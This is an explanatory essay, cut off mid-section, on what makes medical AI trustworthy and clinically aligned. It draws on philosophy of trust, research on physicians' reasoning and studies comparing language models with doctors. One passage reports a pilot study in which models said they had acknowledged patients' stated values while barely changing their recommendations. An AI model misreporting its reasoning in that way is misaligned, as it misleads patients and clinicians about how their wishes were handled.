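# Trustworthy and clinically aligned medical AI: what expert-like reasoning would require

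## What do "trustworthy" and "clinically aligned" mean for medical AI?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose illness, predict its course or plan treatment. Many systems return only a label or a number, such as the probability that an X-ray shows pneumonia. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini instead use a patient's history and test results to write a diagnosis, a treatment plan and reasons that read much like a physician's notes. Developers and regulators want these systems to be trustworthy, meaning that their properties justify relying on them. They also want them to be clinically aligned, meaning that their reasoning and decisions fit the standards of good clinical practice, including the patient's own goals. Researchers use both terms in several ways, and counting correct answers is not enough to show that a system is trustworthy or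 clinically aligned.

An invented case shows why. A 47-year-old woman has had her left ankle in plaster for three weeks. Her left calf is swollen, and this morning she became breathless, with a sharp pain on the left side of her chest. A language model diagnoses pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, and a CT scan confirms it. Its explanation is that the swollen calf and the chest pain are both on the left, and that a clot from the left leg travels to the left lung. The second claim is false. The veins of both legs join before they reach the heart, which pumps the blood to both lungs, so a clot from either leg can lodge in either lung.

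The mistake doesn't harm this patient, and the answer would pass a test that scored only the diagnosis. But if the next patient has a swollen left calf and pain on the right, the same reason would count against a clot, and a physician who accepted it might send the patient home.

### Language models, chains of thought and classifiers

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from huge quantities of text how to continue a passage. Toma and Yusupov (2026) explain in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that the model uses numerical settings, adjusted during training, to calculate how probable each possible next word is, given the words before it. It repeats this step to produce a whole response, so the same procedure generates both the diagnosis and the reasons for it.

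A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model produces before or alongside its answer. The term first named a prompting technique, which *Critique of impure reason*, a review of reasoning in medical LLMs, describes as breaking a problem into intermediate steps. A "reasoning model" is an LLM trained to produce a long chain of thought before it answers; OpenAI's o1 series was an early example. Developers often train these models on worked examples first and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some designs the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Such a score would have rewarded the answer about the clot despite its false anatomy.

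A single-task classifier, by contrast, learns from many expert-labelled X-rays to distinguish, say, pneumonia from no pneumonia. Given a new image, it returns a category or a probability, and the same image always yields the same output. Testers can measure its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it detects) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). Its output doesn't include reasons, so producing an explanation requires another tool.

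Classifiers can also be right for the wrong reason. Toma and Yusupov cite research on COVID-19 X-ray models that relied on incidental image features instead of signs of disease and failed at new hospitals. Investigators had to search for the faulty basis of the classifiers' output. An LLM fluently explains its own answer, and readers can easily mistake that explanation for an account of how the model produced it.

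### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Relying on a system means acting as though its output is right, which a physician sometimes does while doubting it. Trust is an attitude, which most philosophers treat as reliance plus some extra factor, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. They disagree about what the factor is. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that an alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, whereas a person who lets us down can betray us. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever or whatever receives the trust. Trust can exist without trustworthiness, since someone may have good evidence for trusting a person who turns out not to deserve it.

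Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be trustworthy at all. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that it cannot, distinguishing trust from reliance. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, while a patient trusts a longtime family doctor. Some accounts explain the difference by the doctor's concern for the patient's interests, and others by the doctor's obligation to make a genuine effort and the blame deserved for withholding it. Software has no motives, and blaming it for a missed diagnosis would be misguided, so Hatherley would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, similarly argues that AI meets the conditions of what philosophers call the rational account of trust, but that this account does not describe real trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust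 between agents does allow for a trustworthy medical AI.

Much of this debate is about terminology, but one part has practical consequences. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) adopts an account in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable. If that is right, a course that teaches physicians to trust an output teaches them to check it less. Hanhart and Zohar would instead place trust in the developer, the regulator and the hospital, which have made commitments and can be held accountable for them. They would have physicians decide for each patient whether to rely on the output. *Before and beyond trust* (Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2021) applies a related argument to the public. It calls for enforceable regulation to make AI companies' behaviour predictable before anyone asks patients to trust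 them.

Medicine and regulation mostly use "trustworthy" in a less demanding sense, which avoids Hatherley's objection because it doesn't require motives. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports an international panel's agreement that only warranted trust should be promoted, and notes that the literature calls systems trustworthy when they warrant trust. There are checklists for this, such as the FUTURE-AI initiative's, which lists fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, which reports on an expert workshop, cautions that technical conditions alone cannot define trustworthy AI. That seems right, if only because clinicians may be justified in relying on the same software in one clinic but not in another.

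In the thin sense, trustworthiness is a property of the system, so a survey of how much physicians like or believe the system doesn't measure it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review covering thirty years of research, found that some studies appear to conflate trust and trustworthiness with perceived usefulness or satisfaction.

### Three senses of clinical alignment

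In AI research generally, alignment means getting systems to behave according to human values, intentions and expectations. *Safety challenges of AI in medicine* (2024) applies that definition to medicine and adds the difficulty of deciding which values to build in. "Clinical alignment" is a looser term, and papers that use it often measure quite different things.

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines healthcare alignment as fit with professional standards and clinician preferences. It presents a score of 33.4% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations that graders mark against written criteria, as a baseline for clinical alignment. But the paper's own data show that physicians often disagree in their preferences. Three physicians independently chose the better of two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions, and all three agreed on only 55.2% of them,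 compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random.

*The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical alignment as "human trust" and measures it by specialists' ratings of reasoning and treatment feasibility. The study trained versions of one model on infertility records. A version trained with reinforcement learning matched the recorded decisions best on average, but in a blind review of 100 cases, two specialists chose a plainer version's response as the best 51.2% of the time, against 26.2% for the reinforcement-learned one. The result is tentative because there were only two reviewers and they agreed only marginally. The definition is a bigger problem than the sample, because a persuasive explanation with a false step in it could earn the specialists' trust and so count as aligned.

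Three senses are worth keeping apart, because a system can satisfy one and fail another.

In one sense, a medical AI is clinically aligned when its reasoning meets the standards physicians apply to each other's reasoning. The facts should be true, the findings should bear on the diagnosis in the way the text claims, and the text should address the serious alternatives. The explanation of the clot fails to meet these standards, even though the diagnosis was right.

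Clinical alignment can also concern decisions, which should follow accepted guidelines and put dangerous possibilities first. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents VerClin, a system built around this idea. In its constructed example, a 52-year-old man has had chest tightness on exertion for four days. His first troponin, a blood test for heart damage, is normal, but he has just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore calf. An answer based only on likelihood might suggest discharge. But the paper cautions that "clinical probability and clinical consequence are not interchangeable", since a blood clot could kill him even if it is unlikely.

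VerClin therefore turns guidelines into logical rules, each with triggers that bring the guideline into play and exclusions that rule it out. A separate program checks the rules against the case and marks each condition as supported, contradicted, both or unknown, so that the normal troponin cannot cancel the flight and the sore calf. AI reviewers assigned to different specialties then screen the matching guidelines, and VerClin orders those that pass by a simple sum:

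d = 1 + p + s

Here p runs from 0 for critical guidance to 3 for low-priority guidance, and s runs from 0 for a strong trigger to 2 for a weak one. Guidelines with lower totals come first. A critical guideline with a weak trigger scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, and a low-priority guideline with a strong trigger scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so the guidance on the possible clot comes before the better-supported but less important advice.

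On HealthBench Hard, VerClin scored 50.44, against 45.71 for a model that was simply given the five most relevant guideline texts. The gain is hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues drew the guidelines from HealthBench's own marking criteria and refined the rules using failures from the benchmarks they tested on. They accept that the scores do not show how VerClin would do on unfamiliar material. Also, nothing forces the LLM that writes the final response to follow the guidance it receives.

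In the remaining sense, alignment means that choices should fit what the patient values. A guideline may favour hospital treatment for a clot, but a dying patient who wants to stay at home may reasonably refuse it. Clinicians usually handle this by asking patients informally about their preferences, as *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), a study of triage, observes.

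Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether LLMs take such preferences into account. Basu gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, varying the patient's statement, for example that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Each model rated the aggressiveness of its own recommendation from 1 to 5. Whenever the patient stated a preference, all four reported having acknowledged it. Yet their ratings differed by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points from those given without a preference, and not always in the direction the patient wanted. This was a pilot with two cases, one run per condition and models that newer ones have since replaced, and nobody had established how far the ratings should have moved. It does show that a model's acknowledgment of a patient's values is poor evidence that those values changed its recommendation.

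### Thinking like an expert and meeting an expert's standards

Some developers pursue alignment by having models imitate how clinicians reason. *Teaching Large Language Models to Think Like Clinicians*, a researcher's account of one such project, describes making a single model reason in sequence as a junior doctor, a senior doctor and a head doctor. *Cognitive alignment in cardiovascular AI* proposes a broader goal: a system's reasoning and presentation should correspond to clinicians' mental processes and enhance them. Physicians can more easily follow and challenge a system's reasoning when it takes a familiar form.

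Copying how experts think is still a different goal from meeting the standards by which they judge reasoning. Experts often recognise a disease at a glance without being able to say fully how, and they miss things when tired, so a perfect copy of their thinking would include those misses. A system can also meet the standards by methods no physician uses, as VerClin's rule-checking program is meant to do. A model that imitates how physicians talk on a ward round can still get the anatomy wrong.

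Ren and colleagues offer a more abstract standard, describing medical reasoning as a cycle of proposing diagnoses that could explain the findings, working out what each would predict, and weighing the accumulated evidence. We can check whether a written argument does these things without asking whether its author resembles a doctor. Ren and colleagues consider it unclear how close current methods come to this ideal, and they found a marked gap between models' exam results and their accuracy on tasks built from hospital data.

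All of these judgements apply to expressed reasoning, the reasoning visible in the response, and not to the computation that produced the answer. Some researchers move quickly from one to the other. *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, treats the visible chain of thought as a way to find out whether the model's reasoning agrees with that of medical experts. *Critique of impure reason* defines "reasoning behaviour" as the flow of logic in a system that leads to its conclusion, and equates insight into it with explainable AI. Such insight is worth seeking, but a chain of thought provides it only if the text reflects the computation.

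In the clot case, the model may have used the same-side rule, in which case its explanation accurately reported bad reasoning. Or it may have responded to a familiar combination (a leg in plaster, a swollen calf, sudden breathlessness) and produced the rule afterwards as a justification. The explanation would read the same either way, so finding out which happened requires experiments on the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects the process that produced the answer, and plausible when it convinces a reader.

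### Five requirements

These distinctions give five requirements for a medical AI that offers reasons, and a system can meet any one of them while failing the other four.

1. Sound steps. Each statement in the reasoning is medically true and supports the next. The claim that clots stay on one side of the body fails this.
2. Conclusions that follow the evidence. The diagnosis changes when an important finding changes, and stays put when an irrelevant one does. Moving the woman's chest pain from left to right should not make a clot less likely.
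3. Honest uncertainty. Stated confidence matches how often the system proves right, including for unusual patients. Hanhart and Zohar warn that a model can report a probability of 0.94 while being systematically wrong about its own accuracy for a whole group of patients.
4. Faithful explanation. The reasons on the page are the ones that produced the answer, so that a physician who finds a flaw in them has found a flaw in the system.
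5. Fit with clinical priorities and patient values. Dangerous possibilities get attention even when they are unlikely, and the plan itself moves, along with the wording around it, when the patient wants something different.

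## How do expert physicians reason?

Physicians are the usual standard for judging a medical AI's reasoning, but researchers have studied how physicians think since the early 1970s and still don't agree on what clinical reasoning is. In *Drawing boundaries*, Young, Thomas and colleagues (2018) describe pausing a literature review to check that their team meant the same thing by the term. The members wrote their definitions independently, and the definitions differed. Gruppen (2016), a member of that team, had already observed in *Clinical Reasoning* that many articles on the subject never define it.

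Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* that some researchers use "clinical reasoning" to mean a process in the clinician's mind, some a performance that an examiner can observe, and others the resulting decision. An AI could match physicians' decisions without sharing any of their mental process. The claim that an AI reasons like a physician therefore means little until we know which of the three it refers to.

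### From the patient's story to a diagnosis

In *Educational Strategies to Promote Clinical Diagnostic Reasoning*, a guide for clinical teachers, Bowen (2006) imagines two junior doctors seeing the same patient, a 54-year-old man who woke in the night with the worst pain of his life in one knee. The knee is now red and swollen. He had similar episodes nine months ago and two years ago, and the knee doesn't bother him in between. One doctor has seen several patients with gout, and the other has little experience of it.

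Both start by gathering data from the history and the examination. The experienced doctor then turns the story, often without noticing, into a problem representation, a short summary in clinically meaningful terms. Here it might be "sudden onset of a recurrent, painful process in one joint, in an otherwise healthy middle-aged man". "Last night" has become "sudden onset", and "I've had problems like this before" has become "recurrent". Most of these terms imply an opposite (sudden or gradual, one joint or several), so each favours some diseases over others. The summary also helps the doctor retrieve the right knowledge from memory.

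Physicians store much of that knowledge as illness scripts, which describe who gets a disease, what goes wrong in the body and what the patient experiences. Bowen's script for gout starts with the risk factors, which are being a man over 40, drinking alcohol and taking diuretic drugs. Uric acid crystals form in a joint and inflame it. The patient feels sudden pain in that single joint, usually at the base of the big toe, and the pain tends to come back.

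The idea of a script comes from cognitive psychology and overlaps with the idea of a schema, a ready-made body of knowledge about a kind of object or event. *Scripts and Medical Diagnostic Knowledge* (Charlin and Boshuizen, 2000) explains that a script also specifies which values of each attribute are acceptable for the disease and which one to assume by default. For gout, the default joint is the big toe, but a knee is acceptable, so this patient only mildly surprises the experienced doctor.

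When their teacher asks what is wrong, the less experienced doctor lists infection, rheumatoid arthritis and Lyme disease as about equally likely. The more experienced doctor says gout and explains why the alternatives are less likely. The man looks well and has no wound through which bacteria could have entered, which counts against an infected joint. His other joints are normal, which counts against rheumatoid arthritis. Bowen calls such findings discriminating features because they help separate one candidate from another, unlike pain and swelling, which all the candidates cause.

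The process is less orderly than this description suggests. Hypotheses usually come early and determine what the physician asks next. *Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) describes a young woman who walks in clutching the left side of her head and says that the headache started slowly. The physician thinks of migraine at once and expects to hear about severe, throbbing pain and a dislike of light. If she confirms both, the physician may simply assume that sleep relieves the pain, because it usually does in migraine. But if she has a fever, a second script, brain abscess, also comes to mind, and the physician has to weigh every finding against both scripts until one fits well enough to act on.

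Lubarsky and colleagues report that studies have consistently found experts to differ from novices in what they know and how they organise it, not in general problem-solving skill. Each physician builds scripts from different patients, which helps explain why experts often approach the same problem differently. There may be no single expert line of reasoning for a machine to match. The script concordance test, an exam used in medical education, allows for this variation by comparing each answer with those of a panel.

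### Does fast thinking cause most errors?

The doctor who recognised gout and the one who worked through a list illustrate dual-process theory, the dominant psychological account of diagnosis. The theory distinguishes fast, automatic recognition (often called System 1) from slow, deliberate analysis (System 2). Recognition can be very fast. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* cites experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. Physicians normally combine recognition and analysis, and rely more on analysis when a case is unusual or outside their experience.

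Researchers disagree about whether physicians' errors come from fast, intuitive thinking or slow, analytical thinking. Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) argue in *Cognitive debiasing 1* that most biases, or systematic errors of judgement, arise in fast thinking. Because fast thinking is largely unconscious, physicians seldom correct its mistakes unless they deliberately stop and analyse.

One example from Croskerry and colleagues is a 19-year-old woman in a psychiatric hospital, where staff had attributed her rapid breathing to anxiety. A doctor there sent her to an emergency department to rule out pneumonia. She was taking the contraceptive pill, which raises the risk of blood clots, and her heart was beating fast. The emergency doctors found no pneumonia and cleared her to go back. While waiting for transport, she had a cardiac arrest and died, and the post-mortem found massive clots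 in her lungs. Croskerry and colleagues blame framing, because she had been referred as a possible pneumonia case, and premature closure, or settling on one diagnosis while others are still possible.

The case could just as well illustrate a gap in knowledge. A doctor with a rich enough script for pulmonary embolism might have thought of a clot immediately, without slowing down. Croskerry and colleagues accept that we can't tell from the description which kind of thinking the doctors were using, and that there was still little direct evidence for the role of bias in diagnostic error.

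*Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) argues that knowledge is the main explanation. Studies that encouraged physicians to take longer have not found them more accurate, which is evidence against haste as the cause. In one experiment, physicians had between 1 and 20 seconds to make a diagnosis. With more time they detected slightly more disease but also raised more false alarms, so overall accuracy hardly changed between 5 and 20 seconds. The paper also cites studies in which quicker diagnoses were more often correct, but this is weaker evidence because easy cases are both quicker to diagnose and more likely to be diagnosed correctly.

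Teaching people to watch for biases has also had disappointing results. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned senior medical students to receive this training or no training, and found no difference in their rate of diagnostic error. This is stronger evidence against the training than against the claim that biases cause errors, because a bias could cause many errors and still persist after training.

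An investigation of 100 diagnostic errors, cited in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, attributed only about 3% of them to gaps in knowledge and most of the rest to faulty reasoning. This figure, the best known on the other side, is also open to doubt because the investigators already knew that each diagnosis was wrong. Pelaccia and colleagues report that when members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis looked for biases in written cases, they agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. They also found twice as many biases when the last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong.

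Researchers still disagree about how much bias and gaps in knowledge each contribute to physicians' errors. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, maintain that errors come from both fast and slow thinking and reflect a lack of access to the right knowledge. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) defends the role of bias against earlier work by Norman. A recent review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute to a similar degree. The evidence doesn't establish how much each contributes, but it makes it hard to believe that fast thinking causes most errors and that slowing down would prevent them.

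Deliberate reflection is a more promising way for physicians to check their own thinking. The physician goes back to the case, writes down the findings that don't fit the working diagnosis, and tests the alternatives against the same findings. Studies have found modest benefits, mainly in complex cases. The exercise directs attention to the patient's findings instead of the physician's mental habits. This is an advantage because clinicians are not fully aware of the steps in their reasoning, as *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* notes.

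### Updating a probability

Scripts tell a physician which findings favour which disease. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, states by how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The prior odds are the odds of disease before a test, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. A ratio above 1 makes the disease more likely, a ratio below 1 makes it less likely, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

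Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease and takes a test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The test is positive in 95% of people with the disease and in 10% of people without it, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.111 by 9.5 gives posterior odds of about 1.06, which is a probability of about 51% (1.06/2.06). A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.90, or about 0.056, which gives posterior odds of about 0.006 and a probability of about 0.6%.

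Many people find this easier to follow as a head count. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 95 of them. Of the 900 who don't have it, 90 also test positive. In total, 185 people test positive, of whom 95 (51%) are ill, and 815 test negative, of whom 5 are ill.

The prior probability matters as much as the test. If the prior is 1% instead of 10%, the patient has about a 9% chance of disease after the same positive result, and if the prior is 50%, the chance is 90%. Physicians can also apply the rule repeatedly, using the posterior from one test as the prior for the next. But they can multiply the ordinary likelihood ratios together only if the findings are independent among people with the disease and among people without it. Redness and warmth over a joint, for example, nearly always occur together, so physicians shouldn't count them as separate evidence.

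### How well physicians estimate probabilities

Physicians learn these calculations as students, but the available evidence suggests they do them badly. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners, 89% of them physicians. They read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research. Each cell below gives the practitioners' median estimate, followed by the range from the evidence in brackets.

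| Possible disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise stress test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

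Every median is too high. Morgan and colleagues also compared each person's estimates before and after a test to calculate the likelihood ratio the person had implicitly applied. The median ratio for a positive urine culture was 9.0, which matches the evidence. The practitioners updated correctly, but they started with too high an estimate for a patient who had no pain or difficulty urinating and almost certainly had no infection. For a negative mammogram, however, the median ratio was 1.0 when it should have been between 0.05 and 0.24, so a typical respondent treated the negative result as uninformative.

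The respondents also disagreed widely with each other. After the positive urine culture, the middle half of their estimates ran from 30% to 95%.

Another question required no medical knowledge. It asked how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, if the test has 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Among 1,000 people, the test finds the one who is ill and wrongly flags about 50 who aren't, so the answer is about 2%, but the median answer was 95%. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, a study of 414 family physicians in Istanbul, found the same 95% on a question of this kind, and overestimates in all six of its clinical cases.

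More than half of Morgan and colleagues' respondents were residents, who are still in specialist training, but the attending physicians, who had finished training, made much the same errors. A fairer objection is that physicians rarely put numbers on their beliefs, so someone who writes down a poor number may still treat patients sensibly. One respondent remarked that estimating probabilities "isn't how you do medicine". But 71% of the respondents said they would give antibiotics after the positive urine culture, when the chance of infection was at most 8.3%. Researchers have since put the same cases to language models.

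### Deciding what to do

To decide whether to treat, a physician needs more than an accurate probability of disease, because the probability at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on the harm of treating a healthy person and of missing a sick one. The woman with her leg in plaster now has a confirmed clot in her lung. She will probably need a drug that prevents further clotting, but such drugs can cause serious bleeding. Her physician has to consider which drug suits her, whether she can safely take it at home, and how long she should continue, and she may have views on all of these.

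Cook, Durning and colleagues (2019), in *Management Reasoning*, argue that management decisions call for different reasoning from diagnosis. Diagnosis is mainly classification, and a diagnosis is usually right or wrong, whereas management usually allows several reasonable plans. A patient's preferences should influence how her physician treats a clot, but not whether the physician diagnoses one. The plan also has to change over time, as a drug works or causes problems, so management includes deciding what to monitor and negotiating changes with the patient.

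Researchers know much less about management reasoning than about diagnostic reasoning, and Cook and colleagues leave open whether the two involve different thinking. In *How postgraduate medical trainees conceptualise management reasoning* (2026), trainee doctors described a flexible process in which uncertainty and risk were central. Marking an AI system's management plan against one expert's plan will therefore penalise good alternatives.

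### What to ask of a machine

Any system that gives medical advice should share some of the habits of expert physicians. Other habits exist because physicians have limited working memory and short appointments, and there is no obvious reason to build those into a machine.

The one-sentence problem representation is partly a memory aid. A language model can take in a whole history at once, so compressing it matters less than judging what is important in it. The response should pick out the important findings and characterise them correctly, for instance as recurrent attacks in a single joint. In a companion review, *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo similarly suggest judging problem representation alongside other contributions to a response.

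Relying on default values is a riskier habit for a model to copy. A physician saves a question by assuming that sleep relieves the headache, but a model that writes the same assumption into its reasoning as though the patient had said it has invented evidence. Jiang and colleagues' proposed scoring scheme treats a plausible but undocumented finding as an unsupported claim, which seems the right rule.

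Whether early hypotheses are useful depends on the task. A system that interviews a patient needs them to choose its next question, as a physician does, but one that receives the complete record has no reason to commit to a hypothesis after reading the first line.

The research on physicians gives no grounds for treating the length of a chain of thought as a sign of quality, even if a long one looks like careful System 2 analysis. Models may differ from people here. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Agha, Jalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test whether extended thinking improves models' expressed reasoning as well as their answers, with results due in winter 2027.

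The features of expert reasoning worth keeping are those that would improve any argument, whoever made it. The reasoning should follow the evidence, respect the patient's wishes, compare serious alternatives using findings that distinguish them, and return to the findings that don't fit. It should also allow for more than one defensible treatment plan. Where experts disagree, a machine should have to give a defensible answer, but not necessarily the most popular one.

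Bayes' rule is a better standard for estimating probability than physicians' own judgment. A model that matched the median practitioner in the survey would put a woman's chance of breast cancer at 5% before a mammogram and still at 5% after a negative one. A model need not give a precise figure every time. Morgan and colleagues point out that the necessary data are hard to find for many conditions, and a system required to supply numbers might make them up. But even without exact figures, the estimate should start from how common the disease is in patients like this one, and new evidence should move it in the right direction by roughly the right amount.

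## How do AI systems compare with physicians on diagnosis and treatment decisions?

On difficult written cases, language models released in 2024 and 2025 named the right diagnosis more often than the general physicians who attempted the same cases. One model also scored far higher on treatment decisions, but that test used only five cases and a marking scheme that may have favoured long answers. That model had no clear advantage at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss. Most of this evidence comes from three studies published in 2026, and its strength depends on how the researchers chose the cases, marked the answers and recruited the physicians.

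### Diagnosis and treatment on written cases

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, ran six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series. In five of them, they gave written cases to o1-preview, a model from September 2024.

The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes detailed accounts of puzzling hospital patients. Developers have tested diagnostic software on this series since the 1950s. The model wrote a differential diagnosis for each of 143 cases from 2021 to 2024, and two physicians scored the lists. The correct diagnosis appeared in the list in 78.3% of cases and at the top in 52%. Brodeur and colleagues also report a figure of 97.9%, which includes lists with a diagnosis that was only close or potentially helpful. An earlier study had recorded physicians' answers for 101 of the cases,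 and the model did better than those physicians.

Some of these cases might have been in the model's training data, so Brodeur and colleagues compared its performance on cases from before and after that data ended in October 2023. The model listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The percentages imply that only 34 cases fell after the cutoff, so the comparison would detect widespread memorisation but could miss a modest amount.

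For treatment decisions, the model answered questions about what to do next in five cases based on real patients. Twenty-five physician experts had agreed on the marking criteria, which partly allows for more than one good plan. The model's median score was 89%. In an earlier study of the same cases, the median was 34% for physicians who could use the internet and standard reference works, and 42% for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model.

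The marking may account for part of the 55-point gap. Each score is the percentage of available points that a response obtained, and *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper with fuller methods, mentions no deduction for unnecessary or harmful advice. Without one, a model that lists every reasonable action will outscore a physician who lists only the two that matter. GPT-4's results add to the suspicion, because o1-preview greatly outscored it only on treatment. On a separate set of six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 scored 92% and o1-preview 97%. o1-preview may be much better at planning treatment, or it may write fuller answers, and we can't tell which from the scores.

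Those six diagnostic cases have never been released publicly, so no model could have memorised them. Physicians with ordinary resources had scored a median of 74% on them. With so few cases, the estimate of the model's advantage was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 points worse than the physicians to 40.9 points better.

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview the probability questions on which 553 US practitioners had done so badly. Overall, it did slightly better than GPT-4. On one case, the chance of heart disease after a stress test, it was much closer to the evidence than either GPT-4 or the practitioners. The models' estimates also varied much less than the practitioners', as we should expect when comparing repeated answers from one model with single answers from hundreds of people.

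The model's weakest result was on "cannot-miss" diagnoses, conditions such as a blood clot in the lung that could quickly kill or disable a patient if nobody considers them. Brodeur and colleagues tested it on 18 teaching cases, giving it only the information available at triage, the quick first assessment of how urgently someone needs care. In the median case, the model listed 92% of these conditions, which wasn't significantly better than GPT-4, senior physicians or physicians in training. In at least a quarter of the cases, it listed 62% or fewer. However, its written reasoning earned a perfect mark in 78 of 80 responses, far more often than the physicians' reasoning did.

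The paper's abstract claims that "in all experiments, the LLM outperformed physician baselines", which is stronger than these results support. In the discussion, Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that o1 didn't reliably improve on earlier models on either the dangerous diagnoses or the six unreleased cases. The 2024 version called the model's performance superhuman, a word which appears in neither the final title nor the abstract.

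### Real emergency patients

Most of these comparisons relied on physicians' scores from earlier studies, so the new raters marked only the model's answers and knew a model had written them. In the sixth experiment, which avoided this problem, Brodeur and colleagues randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital and used their unedited records. The December 2024 o1 model and two senior physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses for every patient at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to the hospital. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a physician or the model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

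The table gives the percentage of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right about 51 patients and the better physician about 42. By admission the gap had shrunk to two patients, a difference that means little because the raters gave the same score to only 54% of the diagnosis lists. The model's advantage was greatest at triage, when it had the least information and a good guess is most useful.

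This is the most convincing comparison in the paper, because the patients were real and the marking was blind. However, it compared the model with only two physicians, both specialists in internal medicine, whereas emergency physicians normally assess these patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, and they point out that emergency staff are often less concerned with naming the disease than with deciding who needs treatment immediately and who can go home. The model also depended on other people to question and examine each patient and record the findings.

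### Systems that have to ask for the evidence

A physician meeting a new patient must decide what to ask and which tests to order, but most evaluations of AI leave this out. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit, said in Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by King's colleagues, describes a benchmark they built that requires an AI system to gather the evidence itself, along with their diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper in October 2026.

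The benchmark presents 304 NEJM cases step by step. A physician or an AI first receives two or three sentences about the patient, for instance that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lung images. The physician or AI can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis.

A language model called the gatekeeper holds the complete case and releases only what the player requests. It rejects vague orders, such as "blood work" instead of a blood count, and does not interpret results. At first, it replied "not available" when the published case didn't mention a test, but this revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive. Nori and colleagues therefore had it generate realistic results consistent with the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

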